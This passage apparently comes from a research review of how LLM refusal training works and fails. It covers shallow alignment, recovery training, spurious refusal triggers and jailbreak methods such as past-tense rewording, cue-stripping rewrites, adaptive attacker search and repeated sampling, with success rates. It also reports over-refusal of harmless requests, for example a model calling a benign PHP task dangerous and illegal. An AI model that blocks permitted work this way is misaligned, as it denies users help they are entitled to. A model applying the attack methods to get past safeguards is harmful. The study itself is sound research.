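With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, however, the limit is $C$. The gradient can never exceed $C$, whatever the probabilities are, so the theorem gives no information at this value, which is roughly what Lyu and colleagues measured. They ran the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 256 requests from Qi and colleagues' training set, each with its refusal and its harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off near 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and say that it does not literally verify the assumption. They add that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different wordings would do.

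The theorem therefore applies only to words the model already predicts with near certainty, and training on those would hardly change it. The measurements show that a base model predicts later words more easily than the first ones, but not that it is nearly certain of them. An average of 0.5 may combine many near-certain words with others that the model predicts poorly.

In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A first word with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets a gradient of size 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.5 gets one of size 0.5. The gradient is smaller for each later word, but there are far more of them.

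Even strong gradients on the later words of a refusal would mainly teach the model to continue refusals. The measurements of shallow alignment test how a model continues a harmful answer, but plain supervised refusal training includes no harmful answers. For this kind of training, that gap in the data seems a more direct explanation than weak gradients. Lyu and colleagues' argument is more relevant to DPO, which does train on harmful answers.

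### Recovery at any point in an answer

Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can start producing harmful content later in an answer, even after it has begun to refuse. Training a model to recover from a bad opening may therefore not teach it to recover at other points in the answer.

The proposed training is a version of the min-max game from adversarial training. For each harmful request, the program prepares 32 partial answers that turn harmful at different points. It picks the one where the current model most strongly favours continuing over returning to a refusal, and trains the model to refuse from there. Half of each training batch is again ordinary instructions.

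Lyu and colleagues compared this method with Qi and colleagues' recovery training and with plain refusal training, using the same 256 harmful requests for all three. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI. Each range covers harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
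| Recovery from a bad start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on plain refusals, the usual method for red-team prompts, left the model failing most of the time. Training it to recover from bad starts helped only partly at later points in the answer. A model that had learned to stop whenever it was writing something harmful should do about equally well at any position. Training on points throughout the answer came closer to that result, but it did no better on bad starts, and did somewhat worse on them with another model, Gemma-2-9B.

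The scoring weakens these results. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of common refusals. The training teaches the model to return to a refusal, so it also teaches the phrases on that list. An answer with an apology followed by harmful content would count as safe. Lyu and colleagues also tried four published attacks with the standard scoring of HarmBench, another test set. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. They compared the new model only with the original Llama in this test, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the worst point caused the drop.

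### Rival explanations

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how predictable the words are. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores finished answers. Let $h_t$ be the harm score that the model's answer can be expected to get, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

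$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is large if the choice of token changes how harmful the answer is likely to be. In the bookshop example, starting with "Sorry" might bring the chance of a spoiler close to zero, while starting with "Chapter" might bring it close to one. The first word would then get a strong gradient. If no later word can change the score, $h_t$ doesn't depend on the choice of token at those later positions, and the covariance there is exactly zero. "Harm horizon" is Young's term for the last position where the choice of token still affects the score.

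Real answers may not have such a sharp horizon, because an answer can open with a refusal and then give harmful details. Young also proves a milder result for such cases, that the gradient fades as later words affect the score less. The paper is purely theoretical, and Young notes that it treats harm as a matter of tokens, although harm depends on meaning.

Young's analysis also gives a theoretical basis for recovery training. Suppose training penalizes the model at every position where, partway through a harmful answer, it gives too little probability to words such as "Sorry". Beyond the horizon, the model best responds to this penalty by raising the log-odds of recovering by a fixed amount. If the base model would recover 1% of the time and the penalty adds 5 to the log-odds, the rate rises to about 60%. Young points out that stopping midway isn't always safer, because a finished answer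 may include important context.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a third explanation, arguing that the structure of the loss favours early positions. The first words of an answer influence every later prediction, so the computation behind them receives gradient from many terms of the loss, while the computation behind the last words receives it from few. This argument seems incomplete, because the gradient from a later word trains the early computation to help predict that later word, which isn't the same as changing which word comes first.

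Bach and colleagues found that the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. The tokens that were still more likely under the base model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. They then made these tokens less likely while the aligned model was writing, in proportion to the difference in likelihood. This reduced harmful answers after a bad four-token opening from 47.5% to 0.2%.

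In effect, this method exaggerates whatever difference safety training has already made. Its success suggests that the small differences after the fourth token had something to do with harm. Training on early words also shifts later predictions because every position uses the same weights, but Young expects any such shift beyond the horizon to be unrelated to harm. The two findings are compatible if the harm was still undecided after four tokens.

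Bach and colleagues also built the method into training. The rate of harmful answers after a bad start fell from 96.1% to 16.4% in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in another.

Later words also do not always stay close to the base model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each word of an unsafe answer becomes after alignment. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged training method. These are natural logarithms, so a typical unsafe word became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method. Shallow alignment is therefore common but not inevitable. The gap in the data is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, because adding a few hundred examples of recovery removed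 most of the failures after a bad start.

### What the first word depends on

A model processes the whole request before it computes the probabilities for its first word, so if it weighs the possible harm, it can do so before it writes anything. A person may also think a request over carefully and then just answer "no". The cue rule and the intent rule from the bookshop would both make a model differ from its base version at the first word and hardly at all afterwards, so measurements of divergence can't show which rule a model follows.

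A model that refuses because of harm should have the same reason to stop partway through a harmful answer, so failing to stop seems to be stronger evidence that training hasn't changed how it reasons about harm. But the text already written may simply have more influence on what the model writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, which suggests that a model can detect the harm and keep writing.

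The early decision can also follow a written assessment. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent in writing, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Under the same instructions, the models before and after this training diverged throughout the assessment, most around the decision, and progressively less during the reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the method raised the average share of safe answers in long conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests on one test from 10.0% to 20.4%.

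Ma and colleagues then removed each part in turn. Without the stated decision, safety fell on every test, and against human-written attacks it dropped below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests. The assessment seems to have mattered most for deciding which requests to refuse.

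## Which features of a request do models learn to refuse?

In the bookshop example, harmless requests containing an alarming word distinguished the cue rule from the intent rule. Similarly, each harmless request that a real model refuses is a clue to what besides harm triggers refusals.

XSTest, a widely used collection, contains 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to resemble harmful ones. Current models now rarely refuse them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that six production models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts in August 2026. But the same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. Developers may have fixed the familiar examples without removing the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, though the higher rates may also partly reflect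 the ambiguity of many FalseReject prompts.

A single alarming word can lead a model to refuse a harmless request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight open models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no alarming connotations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points. They also added alarming words to the end of 20 harmless prompts that one model almost always answered, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. So an alarming word may change how a model interprets a request, and not only trigger a refusal directly.

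These experiments don't show where the sensitivity comes from, because the researchers didn't compare the models before and after safety training.

### Accidental correlations in training data

Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims. Each dataset also has incidental features, such as a subject or turn of phrase that is much rarer in the others. A model can learn to produce a dataset's behaviour whenever one of these features appears. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) named the problem after these chunks of data and built two tools to study it.

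The first tool, SURF, searches for failures using only a model's answers. The user describes the kind of failure to look for, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF starts with a long list of prompt attributes, for example that a prompt is in Russian or is about cars. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and the model under test answers them. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF saves the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute $a$ a weight:

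$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of saved prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. The term $\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$ is 1 if the prompt has attribute $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. SURF then draws the next round's attributes in proportion to their weights. For example, if "mentions a payment" belongs to two saved prompts that scored 90 and 80, and "is in Russian" belongs to one that scored 20, SURF is 8.5 times as likely to draw the first attribute as the second.

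SURF searched for wrongful refusals and kept the 75 worst-scoring outputs out of many thousands for each model. All 75 were wrongful refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini. The share was 97% for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1%, or one output, for Claude Opus 4.5. Because SURF selected the worst outputs, these figures don't show how often the models wrongly refuse everyday requests.

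Ordinary tests rank these two models in the opposite order. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own results, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Both findings could be right if Sonnet's wrongful refusals occur mostly on requests with unusual features that ordinary tests seldom include.

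In one of SURF's outputs, a user asks Sonnet 4.5 for a PHP function called purchaseVoucher that does the same thing as an existing function, getInvoiceList. Sonnet replies that the request is extremely dangerous and probably illegal, and warns about unauthorised access to financial data. Murray and colleagues attribute the refusal to words such as "invoice" and "voucher", but they can't directly observe which feature caused it. The request is also odd because a function with that name would normally buy something, not list invoices.

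To find causes, the researchers needed a model with public training data, so they used Tülu 3, which has about 940,000 public training examples. Their second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. Beforehand, a language model describes each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. TURF then identifies what was wrong with the failed response, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses, and counts how many of the corresponding prompts fall into each group. The likely trigger is the feature of the failed prompt whose group has the highest count.

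Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted code. TURF traced this to coding datasets full of formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

The clearest example of a learned refusal comes from Tülu 3, which refused all sorts of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Its training data contained several examples of refusing to give technical details of the phone, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model learned to refuse questions about the phone instead.

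To test whether the correlated data caused the behaviour, Murray and colleagues also trained models on altered datasets. In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, a user asks when somebody invented something they didn't invent, such as James Watt and the aeroplane, and the model corrects the mistake. The trained model also rejected true claims in that format, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding ones that accept true claims, made the error less common, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. In another experiment, Tülu 3 stopped ending certain maths answers with "I hope it is correct" when the researchers removed the phrase from the training data.

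These experiments show that training examples caused a mistaken correction and a stock phrase. They make the same explanation plausible for refusals, but the researchers didn't retrain a model without the iPhone examples. Later stages of training didn't reliably remove the other accidental habits they tracked. Reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and the habits also appeared in the largest version of Tülu 3, which has 405 billion parameters.

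### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied refusals directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Harmful training requests usually contain a good deal of harmless material. For example, a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Training a model to refuse that request could also teach it to associate refusal with those harmless parts. Red-team data consists largely of such requests, so any retraining on it carries this risk.

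The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They call these rewritten requests refusal triggers. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. Level 1 changed the words but kept all the people, things and actions. Level 2 could drop one of these, and level 3 could drop any number.

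The training used a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{(x_h,\,y_r)} \ell(x_h, y_r;\theta) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{(x_b,\,y_a)} \ell(x_b, y_a;\theta)$$

The first sum covers harmful requests $x_h$ and their refusals $y_r$, and the second covers harmless requests $x_b$ and their answers $y_a$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains only on refusals. A Llama 3 model trained this way refused at least 96% of the harmless requests at every level, which suggests that it learned to refuse almost anything. The results with $\alpha = 0.2$ are more informative, and the table shows the share of harmless requests that two models refused before and after this training. The Llama 3 model was a version with its safeguards removed, and Llama 2 received a form of recovery training.

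| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Changing the words alone made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on exact phrases. They seem to have learned to refuse particular situations, such as taking documents from an office. Part of the decline occurs because level 3 requests are vaguer and sound more innocent, and the models refused fewer of them even before training. But training also had less effect on these requests. It raised Llama 3's refusals by 68 points for the triggers and 43 points for level 3 requests, and Llama 2's by 45 and 29 points.

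If models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests, training them to answer those parts should reduce refusals of harmless requests. Xue and colleagues used 248 of these parts, called triggers, as the harmless examples in the training data, in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama 3 model refused 96% of school mathematics problems when trained with Alpaca and 1% when trained with the triggers.

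A model that refuses arithmetic isn't responding to alarming cues, so this comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers' reinforcement learning experiment is a fairer test, because the model refused no mathematics problems with either dataset. On harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, it refused 67% after training with Alpaca and 18% after training with the triggers, compared with 10% before any safety training. But training with the triggers also left the model less safe, with an attack success rate of 25% on SorryBench, compared with 8% with Alpaca. The researchers scored both refusals and attacks by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed refusals worded differently.

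The triggers also had to be close to the harmful requests. The Llama 3 model refused 21% of ordinary conversational requests after supervised training with the original triggers, but 60% after supervised training with their level 3 versions. A close match gives the model an example in which the situation is the same and only the harm is missing, like the 20 harmless prompts in the bookshop's training set that mention a murderer.

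### The stock refusal sentence

The wording of the refusals in training data also affects which requests a model refuses. Refusals can be very uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock sentence from the explanation that usually follows it. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The harmful requests stayed the same, but the responses to them contained the stock sentence, the explanation or both. An explanation alone might say that counterfeiting money is illegal and can bring severe penalties, without announcing a refusal. Kim and Kim then tested the models on XSTest, on a similar set called OKTest, and on harmful requests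 from MaliciousInstruct. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including some further variations.

| Response to harmful requests in training | Answered, XSTest | Answered, OKTest | Answered, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% |
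| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Adding an explanation after the stock refusal sentence in the training data didn't help the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Training on the explanation alone helped a great deal, though the model also answered a few more harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, for example, the model trained on both parts refused, while the one trained only on explanations gave instructions.

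The most surprising result is that the polite opening, "Thank you for asking!", was almost as damaging as the stock sentence, even though it has nothing to do with refusing. Much of the problem seems to be that the opening is fixed. If every response to a harmful request begins with the same words, the model can learn to produce them at the first sign of danger, and an explanation of why it won't help follows naturally. An explanation with no fixed opening begins differently for counterfeiting and for burglary, so the model has to use more of the request to predict its first words. Kim and Kim's measurements fit this account. The stock sentence made the model's first word more predictable and more sensitive to the removal of an alarming word from the prompt.

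Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that training can attach refusals to a particular word. They chose five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot") and trained one model for each on explanations, adding the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained that word. They gave every model 50 harmless questions for each of the five words. The "shoot" model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, while the other models answered at least 88%. The "steal" model answered 52% of the harmless "steal" questions, while the others answered at least 64%.

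The effect was weaker for "money". The targeted model answered 36% of those questions and the other four answered 42%, but a model trained with no stock sentences answered 60%. Most of the drop from 60% to 36% therefore came from having the stock sentence anywhere in the training data. The remaining six-point difference is only three questions out of 50.

### Training on borderline requests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tried to teach models to distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only look harmful. They built 16,000 prompts of the second kind, covering 44 subjects. One language model wrote the prompts, using people, places and objects from harmful requests, and another judged whether they were unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators then helped select about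 1,100 prompts for a test set, choosing ones that a model could answer safely given enough context.

Larger models didn't do consistently better on the test. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fully answered 78% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion answered 56%. The larger model surely knows more about what is dangerous, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain its extra refusals.

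Each training response distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe reading in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a reminder to be careful. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples from Tülu 3's data, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of useful responses from 57% to 99% on the FalseReject test and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts from other researchers. Scores on four tests of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly.

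The smaller gain on OR-Bench is the better guide to what the model learned, because OR-Bench's prompts came from a different process. The scoring was also generous, since safe partial help counted as useful on harmless prompts, alongside full answers, and as safe on harmful prompts, alongside refusals. A model that gave safe partial help in response to every prompt would therefore score 100% on both measures without distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, and FalseReject's training responses come close to teaching that format. The results show that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe by these measures, but it is less certain that the model became better at judging harm.

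### Wording as evidence of intent

One reply is that a model should pay attention to wording because it can't see who is asking or check their story, so the words are most of the evidence it has. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to consider how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for a request. Its example is a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which could come from a malicious person or a worried parent.

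The reply is right that a word can be evidence, but how strong the evidence is depends on how common harmful requests are:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid \text{word})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(\text{word}\mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{word}\mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

In the bookshop's training set, "murderer" appears in 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, so the first fraction on the right is 49. Half the prompts are harmful, so a prompt with the word has a 98% chance of being harmful. In the shop itself, perhaps one customer in 1,000 wants the ending. A prompt with the word then has a less than 5% chance of being harmful, and an assistant using the cue rule would wrongly refuse about 20 customers for each one it rightly refused. Safety training data contains a much higher proportion of harmful requests than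 ordinary use does, so a model can learn to give a word too much weight even if the word is real evidence of harm.

The rest of a request can also show that an alarming phrase is harmless. "Blow up" might be a reason for concern, but not in "blow up a balloon". A model that weighed evidence would ignore the phrase there, and most failures on XSTest and OKTest occur because models don't use context in this way.

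Some phrases reveal intent. When Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from refused prompts, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points. A sensible person would often react the same way, because the deletion changes the request. Their synonym results are harder to defend on these grounds, because swapping synonyms was supposed to leave the request unchanged. But a choice of synonym can still suggest something about the person asking, and language models rather than people checked that the meaning stayed the same.

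Models should also consider how severe the possible harm is when deciding whether to refuse. A one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a poisoner deserves more weight than the same chance of spoiling a novel. This may justify some of Opus 4.5's refusals of harmless requests, which were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Refusing still has drawbacks, and Anthropic tells its models never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

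Recent production models' refusals also seem to depend on whether an answer would give someone the means to act, which is more closely connected to harm than alarming vocabulary is. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. The rewriting also changed the wording, but a model that refused whenever a subject sounded dangerous would have kept refusing many of these requests.

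## Do refusals hold when the same request is reworded?

Models refuse some harmless requests because they sound alarming. A model that relies on alarming language may also make the more dangerous mistake of answering a harmful request that sounds innocent. In the bookshop example, an assistant using the cue rule would help the customer who wants to dress as the guilty character for a party. Researchers look for this weakness by rewording requests that a model refuses and counting how many it then answers.

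### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested one of the simplest rewordings. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into questions about the past. In the bookshop example, a customer might ask who the murderer turned out to be when the novel first came out. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer.

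GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based program each scored the answers. The past-tense versions raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 88% by GPT-4's scores, from 1% to 65% by Llama-3's, and from 13% to 73% by the program's. With only one rewording per request, the success rate was 57%.

| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
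|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Putting requests in the future tense hardly worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It should have worked about as well as the past tense if the models failed only because they hadn't practised refusing questions in an unusual form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Such questions often are more innocent, but instructions that worked ten years ago usually still work, so a model that considered what someone could do with its answer would give the tense little weight.

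OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, early models that reason in writing before they answer, resisted past-tense requests little better than GPT-4o did. The success rate of these requests was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and 50% on both with Llama-3 as the judge. Summaries of the models' reasoning mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it was about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of these answers were of limited use to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

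Changing the tense of a request still affected how often the leading models of late 2025 gave unsafe answers. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and in Hausa, a West African language. Each model answered each version once. Their judge marked 60.0% of answers to present-tense requests as unsafe, compared with 84.4% for the past tense and 42.8% for the future. For GPT-5.1 in English, changing the tense from present to past raised the rate from 38% to 83%.

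The 60% rate for direct requests is suspiciously high for these models. Some of the requests concerned fairly mild wrongs, such as cheating in an exam. The past-tense version of that request asked how students used to cheat, which an examiner might have a legitimate reason to ask. The study is good evidence that tense still affects what models answer, but weaker evidence of how often they would help with something seriously dangerous.

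### Requests without trigger cues

Changing a request's tense leaves most of its alarming words in place. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed those words. Both work at Labelbox, which supplies data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in finding that free public test sets are poor.

Golchin and Wetter began with two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Many of the requests contain phrases that a real attacker would have little reason to use, such as an open wish not to get caught. To find near copies, they scored the similarity of every pair of requests, with 1 as the maximum. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests nearly duplicated another one, and over 11% still did at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school mathematics problems. HarmBench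 had fewer duplicates, 16% at a threshold of 0.85, but the figure for its matching set of mathematics problems was 3.5%. A model that has learned to refuse one of the duplicated requests gets credit for it several times.

After dropping near duplicates, Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on 207 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. With the original wording, the average attack success rate was 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. Removing the trigger cues raised it to 87.54% and 79.10%. On StrongREJECT, a third set that was not used to design the method, the rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%. Each request was rewritten only once, so retries can't explain the increase.

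Rewriting a harmful request can easily make it harmless, so Golchin and Wetter had a judge model score each answer against the purpose of the original request. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if it served that purpose and included details usable in the real world. Three human experts also rated 100 of the answers. The judge's ratings matched the experts' majority rating in 90% of cases on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with each other less often, in 82% of cases on safety and 77% on practicality.

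These checks make it unlikely that the rewritten requests had become harmless. But GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, and it might have been lenient about its own rewrites. A larger problem is that the rewriting changed the requests' setting as well as their vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter didn't test the two changes separately, so trigger cues may explain only part of the increase.

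An experiment with a much smaller change supports this caution. In their study of alarming words, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the single most alarming word in harmful prompts. The models refused less often, but the harmfulness of their answers rose by at most 0.04 on an automated judge's scale. This suggests that a model that stops refusing when one word changes doesn't always give a harmful answer. However, the study tested only small open models, which may have lacked the knowledge to give one.

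### Fixed disguises and adaptive attacks

Attacks succeeded far less often in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using several kinds of automated attack. Fixed disguises apply the same transformation to every request, such as encoding it. One-shot persuasion rewrites each request once to make it sound justified. In adaptive search, an attacker model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it.

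| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises almost always failed across nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Adaptive methods accounted for 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. These figures include a second adaptive method that Franco ran on only some of the requests. Successful adaptive attacks usually worked within one or two revisions.

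A fixed disguise gives every request the same recognisable form, so a model can learn to refuse anything in that form without understanding the request it hides. An adaptive attack has no fixed form, which makes it a better test of whether a model responds to the harm. The three models refused most harmful requests even after an attacker had revised them, but all three failed to refuse hundreds.

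The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst overall. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5, and almost as often as adaptive search did. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference. But a better attacker should have improved both kinds of attack by similar amounts, and the success rate of adaptive search did not double.

These rates are about a tenth of those Golchin and Wetter found. Franco tested newer models and required four judges to agree, so better training and stricter scoring could each have lowered the rates. The rewrites also differed, and one that adds reasons why the request is legitimate may still contain many alarming words. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test both groups of models on the same rewrites.

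There is some evidence of general improvement. *JailMeter* (2026) compares 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the original request. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. However, some of the smaller models did better than larger ones only because they couldn't follow the complicated attack prompts.

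### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $K = 20$, this is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The attack success rate for the same model is therefore 5% in a study with one attempt per request and 64% in a study with 20.

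The 64% figure applies if every request has the same 5% chance of success on each attempt. If instead 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average chance per attempt is still 5%, but the success rate after 20 attempts is also 5%. Real results should fall between these extremes. If every past-tense request had had a 57% chance of success with GPT-4o on each attempt, the success rate would have passed 98% after five attempts. It was 88% after 20, so some requests must have resisted almost every rewording.

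A model may also answer a harmful request that hasn't been reworded if someone sends it often enough. Most models choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods. They sent each prompt unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, on a setting that made its answers unusually random. The model gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best attack in the earlier comparison, also with about 50 attempts, had succeeded on 88%. The two studies used different judges, but repetition alone seems to have achieved most of what that attack did.

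A rewording that succeeds within 20 attempts therefore needs to be compared with 20 attempts at the original request. Retries don't explain the change-of-tense result, because a single rewording raised GPT-4o's rate from 1% to 57%. They matter more for Franco's figures, because each adaptive search could send a model many versions of a request and still count as one attempt, while persuasion sent only one version. Fable 5.1's similar rates for the two are therefore worse than they look.

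Failed attacks can also be misleading. *ADVERSA* (2026) is a small study in which one language model attacked others over several turns of conversation. It reports that the attacker refused to write three of its attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more robust than it had proved to be. Franco avoided this problem by using attacker models without safety training.

### Disagreement between judges

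In the change-of-tense study, Llama-3 and GPT-4 differed by 23 points when scoring the same GPT-4o answers. Scoring methods can differ by much more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and put them to three open models. A keyword search gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following published scoring instructions gave 2.7%. The keyword search probably counted almost any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, including confused or irrelevant ones.

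Language models can also be poor judges of whether an answer is harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests judges on 596 answers labelled by people. A classifier trained for this task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If half of the answers were harmful, the measured jailbreak success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and 3% or 4% with the least sensitive language model.

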